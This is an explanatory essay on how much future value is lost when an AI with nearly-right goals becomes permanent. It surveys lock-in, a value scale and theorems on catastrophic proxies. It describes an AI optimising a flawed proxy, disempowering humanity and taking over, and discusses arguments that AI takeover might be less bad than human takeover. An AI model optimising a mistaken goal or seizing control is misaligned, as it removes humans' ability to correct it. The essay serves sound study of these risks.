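# How much future value is lost when nearly-right AI goals become permanent

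## The question and the scale on which lost value is measured

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence disagree about how much would be lost if a very powerful AI system with almost the right goals permanently set the course of civilisation. In one hypothetical case, engineers train a system to care about happiness, freedom and knowledge. It learns the first two correctly but gets knowledge slightly wrong, counting how many true facts somebody knows without considering whether they are worth knowing. The system later becomes powerful enough to control everything that happens, and nobody can change its goals after that. A thousand years later, people are happy and free, but there are also vast numbers of minds that know the position of every grain of sand on Mars, and the system keeps converting more planets to make room for more such facts.

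We could describe this as a splendid civilisation with one odd habit, or about as easily as a habit that uses up nearly all the matter and energy within reach, so that most of what could have existed never will. To settle which description is fairer, we have to say what the value of a future is a fraction of, and that takes some definitions.

### Proxy goals and lock-in

The alignment problem is the problem of getting advanced AI systems to act in accordance with human values. According to *The Specification Trap* (2025), in most current methods developers write down, extract or learn some representation of human values, then optimise the system's behaviour towards it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), humans assign a numerical value to each possible state of the world, and the trained system assigns its own. At best, developers can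 guarantee that the system's values pass some test of similarity to the human ones, not that the two match. Values that pass the test are a proxy for the true ones. In the invented case, the tally of facts is a proxy for knowledge worth having.

We should expect current training to produce imperfect copies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method, people rank a model's responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they ranked higher. The rankings capture only part of what people care about. Cross and colleagues also cite older work showing that the preferences of irrational agents can't be inferred from their behaviour alone, and that people who draft contracts can rarely foresee every circumstance. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, acknowledges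 that training is "still far from perfect" and that a given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views. It therefore asks the model not to undermine human oversight, so that people can find and correct such errors.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, applies the word "misaligned" to any AI system whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. This includes both a machine whose goals give no weight to human welfare and the fact-counter, which has most of the goals its makers wanted.

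Correction is possible only before lock-in, an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power are effectively permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a more precise definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in, it is notably uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance. The essay describes how a dominant power could bring this about by writing a constitution, aligning an AI system to enforce it, storing copies of that system in several places, and reloading the original from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goals.

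Under this definition, lock-in can occur even if those in power could change course, as long as they never do. What is locked in can be a goal, with technology, customs and governments still changing under it. Whether any lock-in could really last is disputed, but that is a separate question from how much value would be lost if it did.

### Where the question comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the pessimistic answer in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth", and that losing a single dimension of value can be enough to cause this. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. Flawed realisation,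 the category that covers such outcomes, means that humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed, and so achieves only a small part of the value open to it. One example would be an AI that took over, made a nearly worthless future and kept some humans alive as people have kept giant pandas, a comparison from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought essay. It is unclear whether a permanent future with a third of the possible value would count as "dismally" flawed. The recent Forethought essays are largely about such intermediate futures. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that futures in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what was possible, and *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the idea that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote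 two of the essays in *Better Futures*, supply a scale that includes these intermediate values.

### Giving a future a number

On this scale, extinction has a value of 0. It means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future has a value of 1. This is the future at the 99.99th percentile when all the ways the future could go are ranked by value and weighted by how likely a very well-informed observer would think them. The rare future that goes better still would score a little above 1.

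To place some other future F between the two points, compare a guarantee of F with a lottery. The lottery gives a chance p of a best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction. When p is close to 1 the lottery is the better thing to hope for, and when p is close to 0 the guarantee is. Somewhere between them lies a value of p at which the two are exactly as good as each other, and that p is the value of F, written v(F). The arithmetic is short:

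v(F) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The method needs a moral view that can compare any two prospects. Its rankings must be free of cycles and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that numbers can represent any such ranking, and that choosing the values of two points fixes all the rest, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. The loss is then 1 − v(F). Equal steps count equally, so going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future above 0.5 "mostly-great", but they chose that threshold only for convenience.

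Their main test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, living on Earth or beyond it as they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They may do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, science advances safely, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

Suppose someone gives this future a value of 0.4. A coin-flip between a best feasible future and extinction is worth 0.5, so this person has to say that the coin-flip is better than the utopia, even though it carries a 50% chance that everybody dies and nothing of value ever follows. Many people will want to revise their number when they see this. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the consequence, but they concede that their view is not intuitively obvious, since it implies that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble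 between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. They add that hoping for the gamble is different from choosing it, since a person can think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk on other people's behalf.

*Beyond Existential Risk* reports a stronger-sounding intuition about the same utopia, that no possible future seems good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. This implies only that the utopia is worth at least 0.001 on the scale, so somebody could share the intuition completely and still hold that the utopia loses 99% of what was possible. Refusing the coin-flip would show the utopia to be mostly-great, but that is a much closer call, and closer still when one considers what heads might contain. As MacAskill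 and Moorhouse point out, a civilisation that flourished across a whole galaxy might be worth billions of times as much as one that never left the solar system, and a hundred billion people is a small population for a galaxy.

So everyone in a future worth 0.01 may be delighted with it. The low number measures only how far that future falls short of a better one, which its inhabitants may never have thought of.

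The same test applies to the fact-counting civilisation. Someone who thinks it has lost less than a tenth of the possible value must prefer it to a lottery with a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks it has lost nearly all of that value must prefer the lottery, even if the chance of the best future were small.

Some futures are worse than extinction, so their values are negative. No lottery between the best feasible future and extinction is as bad as such a future, so valuing it requires a different lottery. For a bad future F, we find the probability p at which a gamble with chance p of the best feasible future and chance 1 − p of F is exactly as good as extinction. Setting p + (1 − p) × v(F) equal to 0 gives v(F) = −p / (1 − p). The value of F is −1 if p is 50% and −9 if p is 90%, and it falls without limit as p approaches 100%.

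The zero point also stipulates that nothing valuable follows the end of humanity, though the actual event might be worth more than 0 in expectation. Forethought's essay puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than half if humans died out and most other mammals did not. Even if no intelligence evolved again on Earth, the essay gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos.

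Whose values set the standard matters less than one might expect. A moral realist thinks there are facts about value that hold whatever anyone believes, and an antirealist denies this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accommodates both views by judging outcomes according to the correct value function or, if there is none, the one that reflection would favour. An antirealist can worry about a locked-in future as much as a realist can. Under antirealism, though, two people with different considered values may assign different numbers to the same future without either being mistaken.

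Other people will refuse to give numbers. Some moral views hold that certain pairs of futures are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Others reject impartial goodness, and with it any ranking of whole futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly set these views aside, without calling them unreasonable. But they insist that people who think morality is about more than consequences can still use the scale, because ranking outcomes doesn't commit anyone to always bringing about the best one.

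### Two baselines

Measuring lost value also requires a baseline, and two are in use. The first is the best feasible future, which makes the loss 1 − v(AI), where v(AI) is the value of the future that the AI brings about. The second is whatever humans would have achieved if they had been in control, which makes the loss v(human) − v(AI). Here v(human) is an average over all the ways human control might turn out, many of them poor.

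The loss measured against the best feasible future can differ greatly from the loss measured against what humans would achieve if they stayed in control. MacAskill thinks, roughly, that a humanity which avoids catastrophe should expect less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures. This is a judgement based on philosophical argument, not a measurement. If, for illustration, human control would achieve 0.10 of that value and an AI with a nearly-right goal achieves 0.08, the loss is 0.92 against the best feasible future and 0.02 against human control. Reporting the first figure will alarm people far more than reporting the second, though both describe the same event. If humans would have reached 0.9 by themselves, the second loss rises to 0.82. For anyone who thinks excellent futures are very hard to reach, most reasons to expect little from a slightly mistaken AI are also reasons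 to expect little from slightly mistaken people.

Some conclusions need the second baseline because comparison with an empty future is not enough to support them. Forethought notes that an AI that disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so calling the takeover bad in the long term means judging that civilisation worse than a human-controlled one.

Tom Davidson disputes that judgement in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and reward decent behaviour far more consistently than evolution did in people. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. But he compares AI with the sort of person who would seize the world, who is likely to be worse than average, so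 the comparison is only weak evidence about control by humanity at large. Davidson also grants that an AI takeover would be evidence that alignment had failed, and that heavy training on automated tasks could leave AI systems with drives of little worth to humans.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 forum post, offers a more direct challenge. It argues that if satisfying preferences is what matters, the loss compared with human control might be close to zero, because AI systems will have preferences and satisfy them whether or not they match human ones. The post concedes that this argument weakens considerably if alignment work makes future beings more likely to be conscious. The argument also assumes that it doesn't matter what the preferences are for, and someone appalled by planets full of facts about sand grains would reject that assumption.

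A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* observed that people tend to ask what it would take for the future to go really well, and that the answer usually involves human control. For deciding whether to work on alignment, the commenter said, the relevant comparison is between the average human-controlled world and the average AI-controlled one. Another commenter narrowed the comparison to worlds where alignment only just succeeded and worlds where it only just failed. Nearly-right goals belong in the worlds where alignment only just failed, since the AI there is more likely to have kept some human values.

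The choice also affects priorities. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a roughly zero-value future and, if it does, achieves a tenth of the best feasible value. Removing all the risk adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill counts misaligned AI takeover among the roughly zero-value futures, along with extinction. If a takeover by a nearly-right AI would be worth 0.08, preventing it would gain only 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 gained by preventing extinction.

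## What it can mean for a goal to be nearly right

Whether a takeover by a nearly-right AI could be worth something like 0.08 depends on how the AI's goal differs from the true one. A nearly-right goal could assign almost the correct value to every possible future, or it could be exactly correct about nearly all futures and wildly wrong about the rest. It could also leave out one of the things that matter, or include them all but weigh them wrongly. Depending on the error, a powerful AI might lose a few percent of the possible value or all of it.

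Let U(x) be the true value of a possible state of the world x, and let V(x) be the value the AI's goal assigns to it. The AI brings about the state with the highest V among those it can reach. The loss is the highest U among those same states minus the U of the state it chose.

### Close everywhere

Suppose that U and V never differ by more than some amount e, in any state at all. Let x be the best reachable state by the true values and y the state the AI chooses. Then:

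U(y) ≥ V(y) − e, because U and V differ by at most e at y

V(y) ≥ V(x), because the AI chose y over x

V(x) ≥ U(x) − e, because U and V differ by at most e at x

Together these give U(y) ≥ U(x) − 2e, so the loss is at most 2e. On the scale from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.10 if the error is never more than 0.05, and at most 0.02 if the error is never more than 0.01.

The factor of two arises because the AI can undervalue the best future and overvalue a worse one. For example, it might value a future worth 1 at 0.95 and a future worth 0.901 at 0.951. It would then choose the worse one and lose 0.099. The loss can't exceed 0.10, however powerful the AI is and however strange the futures it can reach.

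*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proves a related bound for reinforcement learning, where a reward function assigns numbers to what an agent does. The paper defines a distance between two reward functions and shows that a small distance limits the regret, which is the reward an agent misses by behaving optimally for the wrong function.

Bounds like these are useful only if e is small compared with the differences between the outcomes the AI can actually achieve, and it is easy to compare e with the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. An agent waits in a common state (reward 0) until it gets a chance to move to a stepping stone (reward −1). From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward M, and then it must return to waiting. The human wants the highest average reward per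 step.

Let M be 1,000 and let the wait last 1,000 steps on average. An agent that keeps going round the loop earns 999 about every 1,002 steps, or about 1 per step. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it is M/20, or 50, instead of −1. By the proxy, staying on the stepping stone forever earns 50 per step, while going round the loop earns only about 1.05. So the agent stays on the stepping stone, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest any behaviour in this world can achieve.

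The proxy's only error is 51, about 5% of the reward at the goal. But the best and worst achievable averages are only about 2 apart, so a guarantee of losing no more than 102 would hold even if the proxy led to the worst average.

It would also be hard to show that a real AI's values are close to ours everywhere. In the forum post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Winter Cross, who led the 2026 paper on fragility, concedes that a small enough gap in every state would exclude the most damaging proxies. But Cross doubts that developers could ever guarantee such a gap, since changing the value function in one tiny region can drastically change the largest gap. Developers can instead check the AI's judgement in a great many cases and find that it is nearly always right.

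### Close in most cases

Cross and colleagues study how much safety a result like that would provide. They define optimisation in a way that doesn't depend on how any particular AI works. Their optimiser is a rule that takes the AI's value function V, a starting probability for each state of the world and a number k, the optimising power, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k increases, the expected value of V never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability ends up in states where V is about as high as possible. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the starting probability of each state x by exp(kV(x)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

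They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimisation brings the expected true value down to that of the worst state in the model. This has to happen under every optimiser and from every starting distribution. In a milder version, the expected true value only has to end up at or below a chosen level, η (eta). The worst state need not be extinction. If the model includes futures worse than extinction, a catastrophic proxy leads to the worst of those.

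Their simplest illustration is a railway junction. Two trains are approaching it, and an AI controls two switches.

| Switches | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees exactly with the humans about three of the four states, but it still chooses the crash. If all four states start out equally likely and we apply the Boltzmann optimiser, the expected human value falls from 0.50 at k = 0 to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50.

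In their general result for a world with N states, Cross and colleagues assume that values run from 0 to 1, that some states are better than others, and that humans give no state a perfect value of 1. Developers use a test to guarantee that the AI disagrees with humans about at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test exactly when β is at least 1/N, meaning that the test allows at least one disagreement. The AI can then value every state correctly except the worst, which it ranks highest. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so a catastrophic proxy could pass even a test that allows only one error in a million.

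Humans who regard some states as perfect seem to be in a better position. If they use at least three different values and give P of the N states a value of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (P + 1)/N. In a world of 1,000 states with 100 perfect ones, the AI would have to be wrong about at least 101 states, or about 10%, including all the perfect ones. A proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser fails, and the AI's scale also stops at 1, so if the AI still gave any perfect state a value of 1, some optimiser could settle there.

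An AI whose only error was to assign the worst state a value of 1 would be indifferent between that state and the hundred perfect ones, so it could choose well only by luck. If its scale went even slightly above 1, one error would again be enough to guarantee the worst outcome.

One theorem in the paper concerns continuous worlds, where a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed set of atoms in a box. The humans' and the AI's value functions both vary continuously, and each reaches 0 at some state and 1 at another. Developers draw states at random from a sampling distribution and guarantee that the two values of a state differ by more than a tolerance α with probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every human value function and every α and β above 0, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes this test.

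The proof is a recipe for building the proxy:

1. Start with the human value function and trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by less than the tolerance α.
2. Find a state that humans value at 0 and add a spike there that rises to 1.
3. Add a second spike somewhere else that goes down to 0, so that the function still covers the whole scale.
4. Make both spikes thin enough that a randomly drawn state lands in one of them with a probability below β.

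The tip of the first spike is now the only state with a value of 1, so a strong enough optimiser puts nearly all the probability close to it. Because human value is continuous, every state near the tip is worth almost nothing.

In a world described by a single number, with uniform sampling and β = 0.001, two spikes that each extend 0.0002 to either side of their centres together take up 0.0008 of the world. A tester who draws a thousand states has about a 45% chance of missing both. More tests would find these two spikes but miss thinner ones.

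With more dimensions, a spike can be wide and still occupy very little of the volume. In a ten-dimensional world, a ball whose radius is a fifth of the world's width takes up less than a millionth of the volume. So an AI could be wrong about a fairly wide neighbourhood of states without random testing ever revealing it.

Such an AI fails the stricter standard, which requires closeness in every state, as badly as possible, because its error at the tip of the spike is 1. The spike hardly affects its average performance because testers sample states by how common they are, whereas the optimiser looks for the state with the highest score. Cross and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on training before deployment alone. They favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better options instead of always taking the best.

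### An attribute left out

A spike is an arbitrary sort of mistake, and it is easier to imagine developers leaving something out because they forgot it or can't measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. It describes the world as a list of attributes, each of which has a minimum and each of which humans want more of. A cost function that rises with each attribute limits the possible combinations, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The AI gets a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and it changes the world step by step to increase that proxy as far as it can.

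They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts towards the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state was not final.

The fact-counting civilisation fits this pattern. Facts worth knowing take more effort to find than the positions of grains of sand, so its AI eventually produces only facts that are easy to find.

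An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster, though. In one of the paper's examples, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is just the sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends up with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1, or 71% of the maximum. In the simulation, which begins with plenty of diversity and well-being, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The pattern is similar whichever two attributes the designers include.

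The loss is unlimited only if two further conditions hold. First, for any utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worth less than u. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough lower bound. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot then eventually pushes true utility down to u or below, for any u and any incomplete set of attributes in the proxy. They also show that without compactness, some incomplete proxies can rise as high as possible while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

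*Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates the conditions with an example. In it, x is the amount of happiness in the world and y is the amount of beauty. True value is x + y, neither amount can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the AI maximises happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure, it ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is 64% of the best total.

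A world can be hideous as well as plain, so suppose the floor for beauty is −10 instead. The AI gives up all ten units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the total falls to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, the total is about −96. Happiness can never go above 4.33 in this world, but the AI will give up any amount of beauty for a tiny increase in happiness because beauty has no weight in its goal.

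Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. The theorem describes what would happen if some floor were low enough, and it might not be. With a floor of 0 and a starting point of 2 units each, maximising happiness alone raises the total from 4 to 4.25. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Under such a function, every state that satisfies the resource constraint is worth at least the minimum, and because the definition ignores the floors, these states extend forever in some directions. Neth finds this exclusion implausible, since a bad proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

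To show this, Neth maps the total of happiness and beauty, x + y, to the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))). The states keep their order, and the AI still ends up in the corner with no beauty, but compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state that is best by the true values has some omitted attribute above its floor. The AI drives all the omitted attributes to their floors, so it can't reach a best state and some value is certain to be lost. Actual Balance, which is stronger, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and any possible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present. In that case the AI eventually makes the world worse than it is now.

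These conditions seem more plausible than compactness, and they require less of a theory of value. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than which others, and Minimal Balance only on which are best. We therefore can't use them to measure how much value is lost. If a world with no happiness and no beauty is worth 0 and the best state is worth 1, the corner is worth 0.64 by the plain total and 0.97 by the squeezed total, although the AI has done the same thing and the states are in the same order. To measure the loss, Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as the utility of the best state minus that of the state the AI reaches. The actual proxy loss uses the present state in place of the best one. In the example with the plain total, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world starts with 3 units of each good, and slightly negative if it starts with 2.

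Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider how designers might avoid all this without listing everything that matters, by having the AI keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Under this rule, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does, so nothing gets worse, but the omitted goods never improve either. They concede that it is difficult to make an AI avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

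Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Neth objects that this requires us to measure every attribute and its importance, when we used a proxy because we couldn't do that. Neth has more hope for stopping when things get worse, but admits that the decline can be hard to notice. Both approaches require someone who can intervene, which nobody can do after lock-in.

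### The right attributes, wrongly weighed

Even if the developers do include everything, an AI could still be wrong about how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Cross and colleagues call the resulting goal a tradeoff proxy. Like true value, it rises whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same, but it may combine the attributes differently.

Their example is an AI that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. It can buy expensive ingredients and make a few excellent meals, or buy cheap ones and make a lot of poor meals. The best combinations lie on the Pareto frontier, where the AI can't get more of one good without getting less of the other. Because the AI values both goods, it always ends up on the frontier. But for any point on the frontier, we can construct a tradeoff proxy that is highest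 at exactly that point. One such proxy leads the AI to serve as many meals as possible, however low customer satisfaction falls, even though higher satisfaction would raise the proxy's score.

The theorem follows from this. If the attributes can't grow without limit, a tradeoff proxy that brings human value down to η or below exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. So wrong weights can reduce human value by at most the difference between the best and worst points on the frontier. In the restaurant, serving nothing and pleasing nobody would be worse than any of those points, and no tradeoff proxy leads there. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the very worst outcome only if the frontier includes a point that doesn't beat even one other possible state in every respect. Cross and colleagues give a diamond-shaped example and describe such shapes as possible but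 not very natural. If the AI could maximise both goods at once, the frontier would be a single point and the weights wouldn't matter.

The theorem allows any weights, however absurd, so it doesn't show how much value would be lost through a moderate error. We can work that out for two goods, a and b, neither of which can be negative. Let the true value be 2a + b and the proxy a + 2b, so that the AI cares about both goods but has their weights swapped.

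Suppose the true value of making amounts a and b of two goods is 2a + b, but the AI swaps the weights and maximizes a + 2b. On a straight frontier, a + b = 1, the AI makes only b, which has a true value of 1. Making only a would have given 2, so the AI achieves 50% of the maximum. On a quarter-circle frontier, a² + b² = 1, the AI makes some of each, with a = 1/√5 and b = 2/√5. The true value is 4/√5 and the maximum is √5, so the AI achieves 80%. A smaller error in the weights loses less value. If the true weights are 1.1 and 1 and the AI swaps them, it achieves 91% of the maximum on the straight frontier and 99.5% on the quarter-circle.

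All of this assumes that true value is a sum. If it is a product, a × b, then having none of one good makes the other worthless, so an AI that ignores b and makes only a keeps none of the possible value on either frontier. The table gives the share of the maximum that an AI keeps in these cases and a few others.

| True value | Proxy | Straight frontier | Quarter-circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | a + 2b | 50% | 80% |
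| 2a + b | a (b ignored) | 100% | 89% |
| a × b | a² × b | 89% | 94% |
| a × b | a + 2b | 0% | 80% |
| a × b | a (b ignored) | 0% | 0% |

An AI that leaves out a good can lose no value, as in the second row on the straight frontier, where making only good a was already the best choice. Defining value as a product of the goods isn't enough to make it fragile. In the third row, the AI gives good a twice the importance it should have and still keeps about nine tenths of the value.

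The fourth row is more worrying. There the AI values both goods, and neither weight is off by more than a factor of two. But it treats the goods as substitutes when each is worthless without the other, and on the straight frontier this loses all the value.

So the size of the loss depends on the world as well as on the AI's goal. The frontier is straight if the AI can always exchange one good for the other at the same rate, and it bulges outwards if each good gets harder to produce as the AI makes more of it. For example, an AI that could turn each new planet into either happy lives or archives of facts, with the same yield every time, would face a straight frontier. If its values were a weighted sum of the two, it would make only one of them.

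### Which of these errors training would produce

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but say this doesn't make them likely. They admit that the proxy with the thin spike isn't natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity.

To work out the probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible value function. One proposal is to use a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to functions that a shorter program can compute, because there is some evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in (formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine). A function with a spike takes many lines to describe in most languages, but it would count as very simple in a language that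 had a one-letter command for it. So by changing the language, we can make the probability of a catastrophe as large or as small as we like. Cross suggests choosing a language in which the functions that some real training method tends to learn have short programs.

Katja Grace gives a more informal reason for optimism in *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She guesses that an AI that learns its values from data would be much less likely to destroy everything than one whose values a person tried to write down. She compares forgetting to write down that consciousness is good to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A modern machine-learning system learns faces imperfectly too, but what it produces usually looks like a face. Even so, she thinks imperfect alignment would be a big problem if an AI took over suddenly, though it would not obviously remove all value.

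The comparison with faces suggests that a learned goal is unlikely to leave out something obvious. But the comparison is about what a system produces most of the time, and the theorems about closeness in most cases show that this guarantees little. An AI that searched every possible picture for the one with the highest score might find one of the exceptions.

Marklund and colleagues also describe how training could systematically lead an AI to mistake a means for an end. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream to be healthy, her AI assistant might conclude that she likes the taste. In a common method of learning rewards, people compare short sequences of events. The algorithm infers rewards as if people judged only what happens within each sequence, but they also consider where it is leading. Marklund and colleagues show that with unlimited data from comparisons of single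 steps, the algorithm learns to reward each state for its long-term prospects, as if being on the way to something good were good in itself.

In their three-state world, this is enough to make the agent stay on the stepping stone forever, as long as the reward at the goal isn't tiny. They expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to return to and the useful but unrewarding ones are easy to stay in, but so far they have proved this only for the three-state world.

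## The argument that small errors in values forfeit almost everything

Years before anyone proved theorems about proxies, Yudkowsky argued that an AI could share nearly all of our values and still produce a future we would find worthless. *Value is Fragile* gives three examples of minds with almost complete copies of human values.

Yudkowsky imagines one mind that lacks boredom, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing again and again. It works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time, across all the space it can reach. Another mind has learned which feelings people enjoy most, but not that people want those feelings to be about something real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it never does any of those things. The last mind gives no weight to conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries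 with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, and he thinks success would look something like that. But if the AI doesn't inherit human values in detail, he expects a dull future whose loss we wouldn't mourn. The essay mostly states this conclusion with little direct argument. Yudkowsky explains that the full case depends on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

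*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, makes a well-known comparison between an AI's goals and a phone number. An AI whose goals are 90% right won't produce 90% of the value, just as a caller who gets nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's number right won't reach a person who is 90% like him. This illustrates the claim well but isn't evidence for it, because phone companies give similar numbers to unrelated people, and whether values work like that is the point in dispute. Values might be more like a recipe, where leaving out the vanilla makes a cake slightly duller but leaving out the flour ruins it, so the loss depends on which part is missing.

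### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares retell the boredom case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use it to show that a creature with many of our desires could still cause a catastrophe if it lacked a crucial one. They don't find the case itself plausible, because engineers who could make a superintelligence care about everything good except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting on its own before they had finished.

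The best-known defenders of the fragility argument expect AI to end up with goals that are far from ours, rather than nearly right. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they predict that an AI grown by current methods would steer towards something that looks weird and pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect. Someone could therefore reject everything they say about the boredom case and still share their overall pessimism about AI.

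Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since it may act nicely for reasons that stop applying once it has many more options. They also distinguish between an AI that has all of our values with a low weight and one that has only some of them. The first might attend to us once it had satisfied its other desires. The second might have one drive a bit like curiosity and another a bit like conservationism. It could then spend vast resources on an unconscious form of curiosity while preserving a version of humanity that it had edited to suit itself, much as humans might edit parasites out of nature.

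Even a goal that sounds right can be interpreted in many ways. Suppose an AI devoted a millionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so humanity would end the first time somebody wished for that. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions.

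Yudkowsky and Soares think any attempt to list every human value with exactly the right weight is doomed. They say an AI could in principle do without such a list if its goal were to do what humans are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. MIRI proposed this in 2013 under Bostrom's term "indirect normativity". Yudkowsky and Soares think giving an AI this goal is far beyond what current training can achieve.

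### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out step by step, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Human values have many parts, which don't reduce to one another.
2. Some of the parts are individually necessary. A future without one of them is worth almost nothing, however much it contains of the others.
3. The AI's goal leaves out a necessary part.
4. The AI steers the future strongly towards whatever its goal ranks highest.
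5. Nothing else puts the missing part back.

If they're all true, the AI's future is worth close to 0.

The claim that values have many parts is probably the easiest to accept. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including both happiness and freedom. *Complexity of value* challenges the idea that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. It describes a powerful AI that cares only about happiness and so has no use for freedom. The AI would make a large number of brains and set each to maximum happiness.

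MIRI holds that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest computer program that outputs a description of them would be long. It holds that this would be true even after we had idealised our preferences, so a randomly generated goal would be very unlikely to include what we care about.

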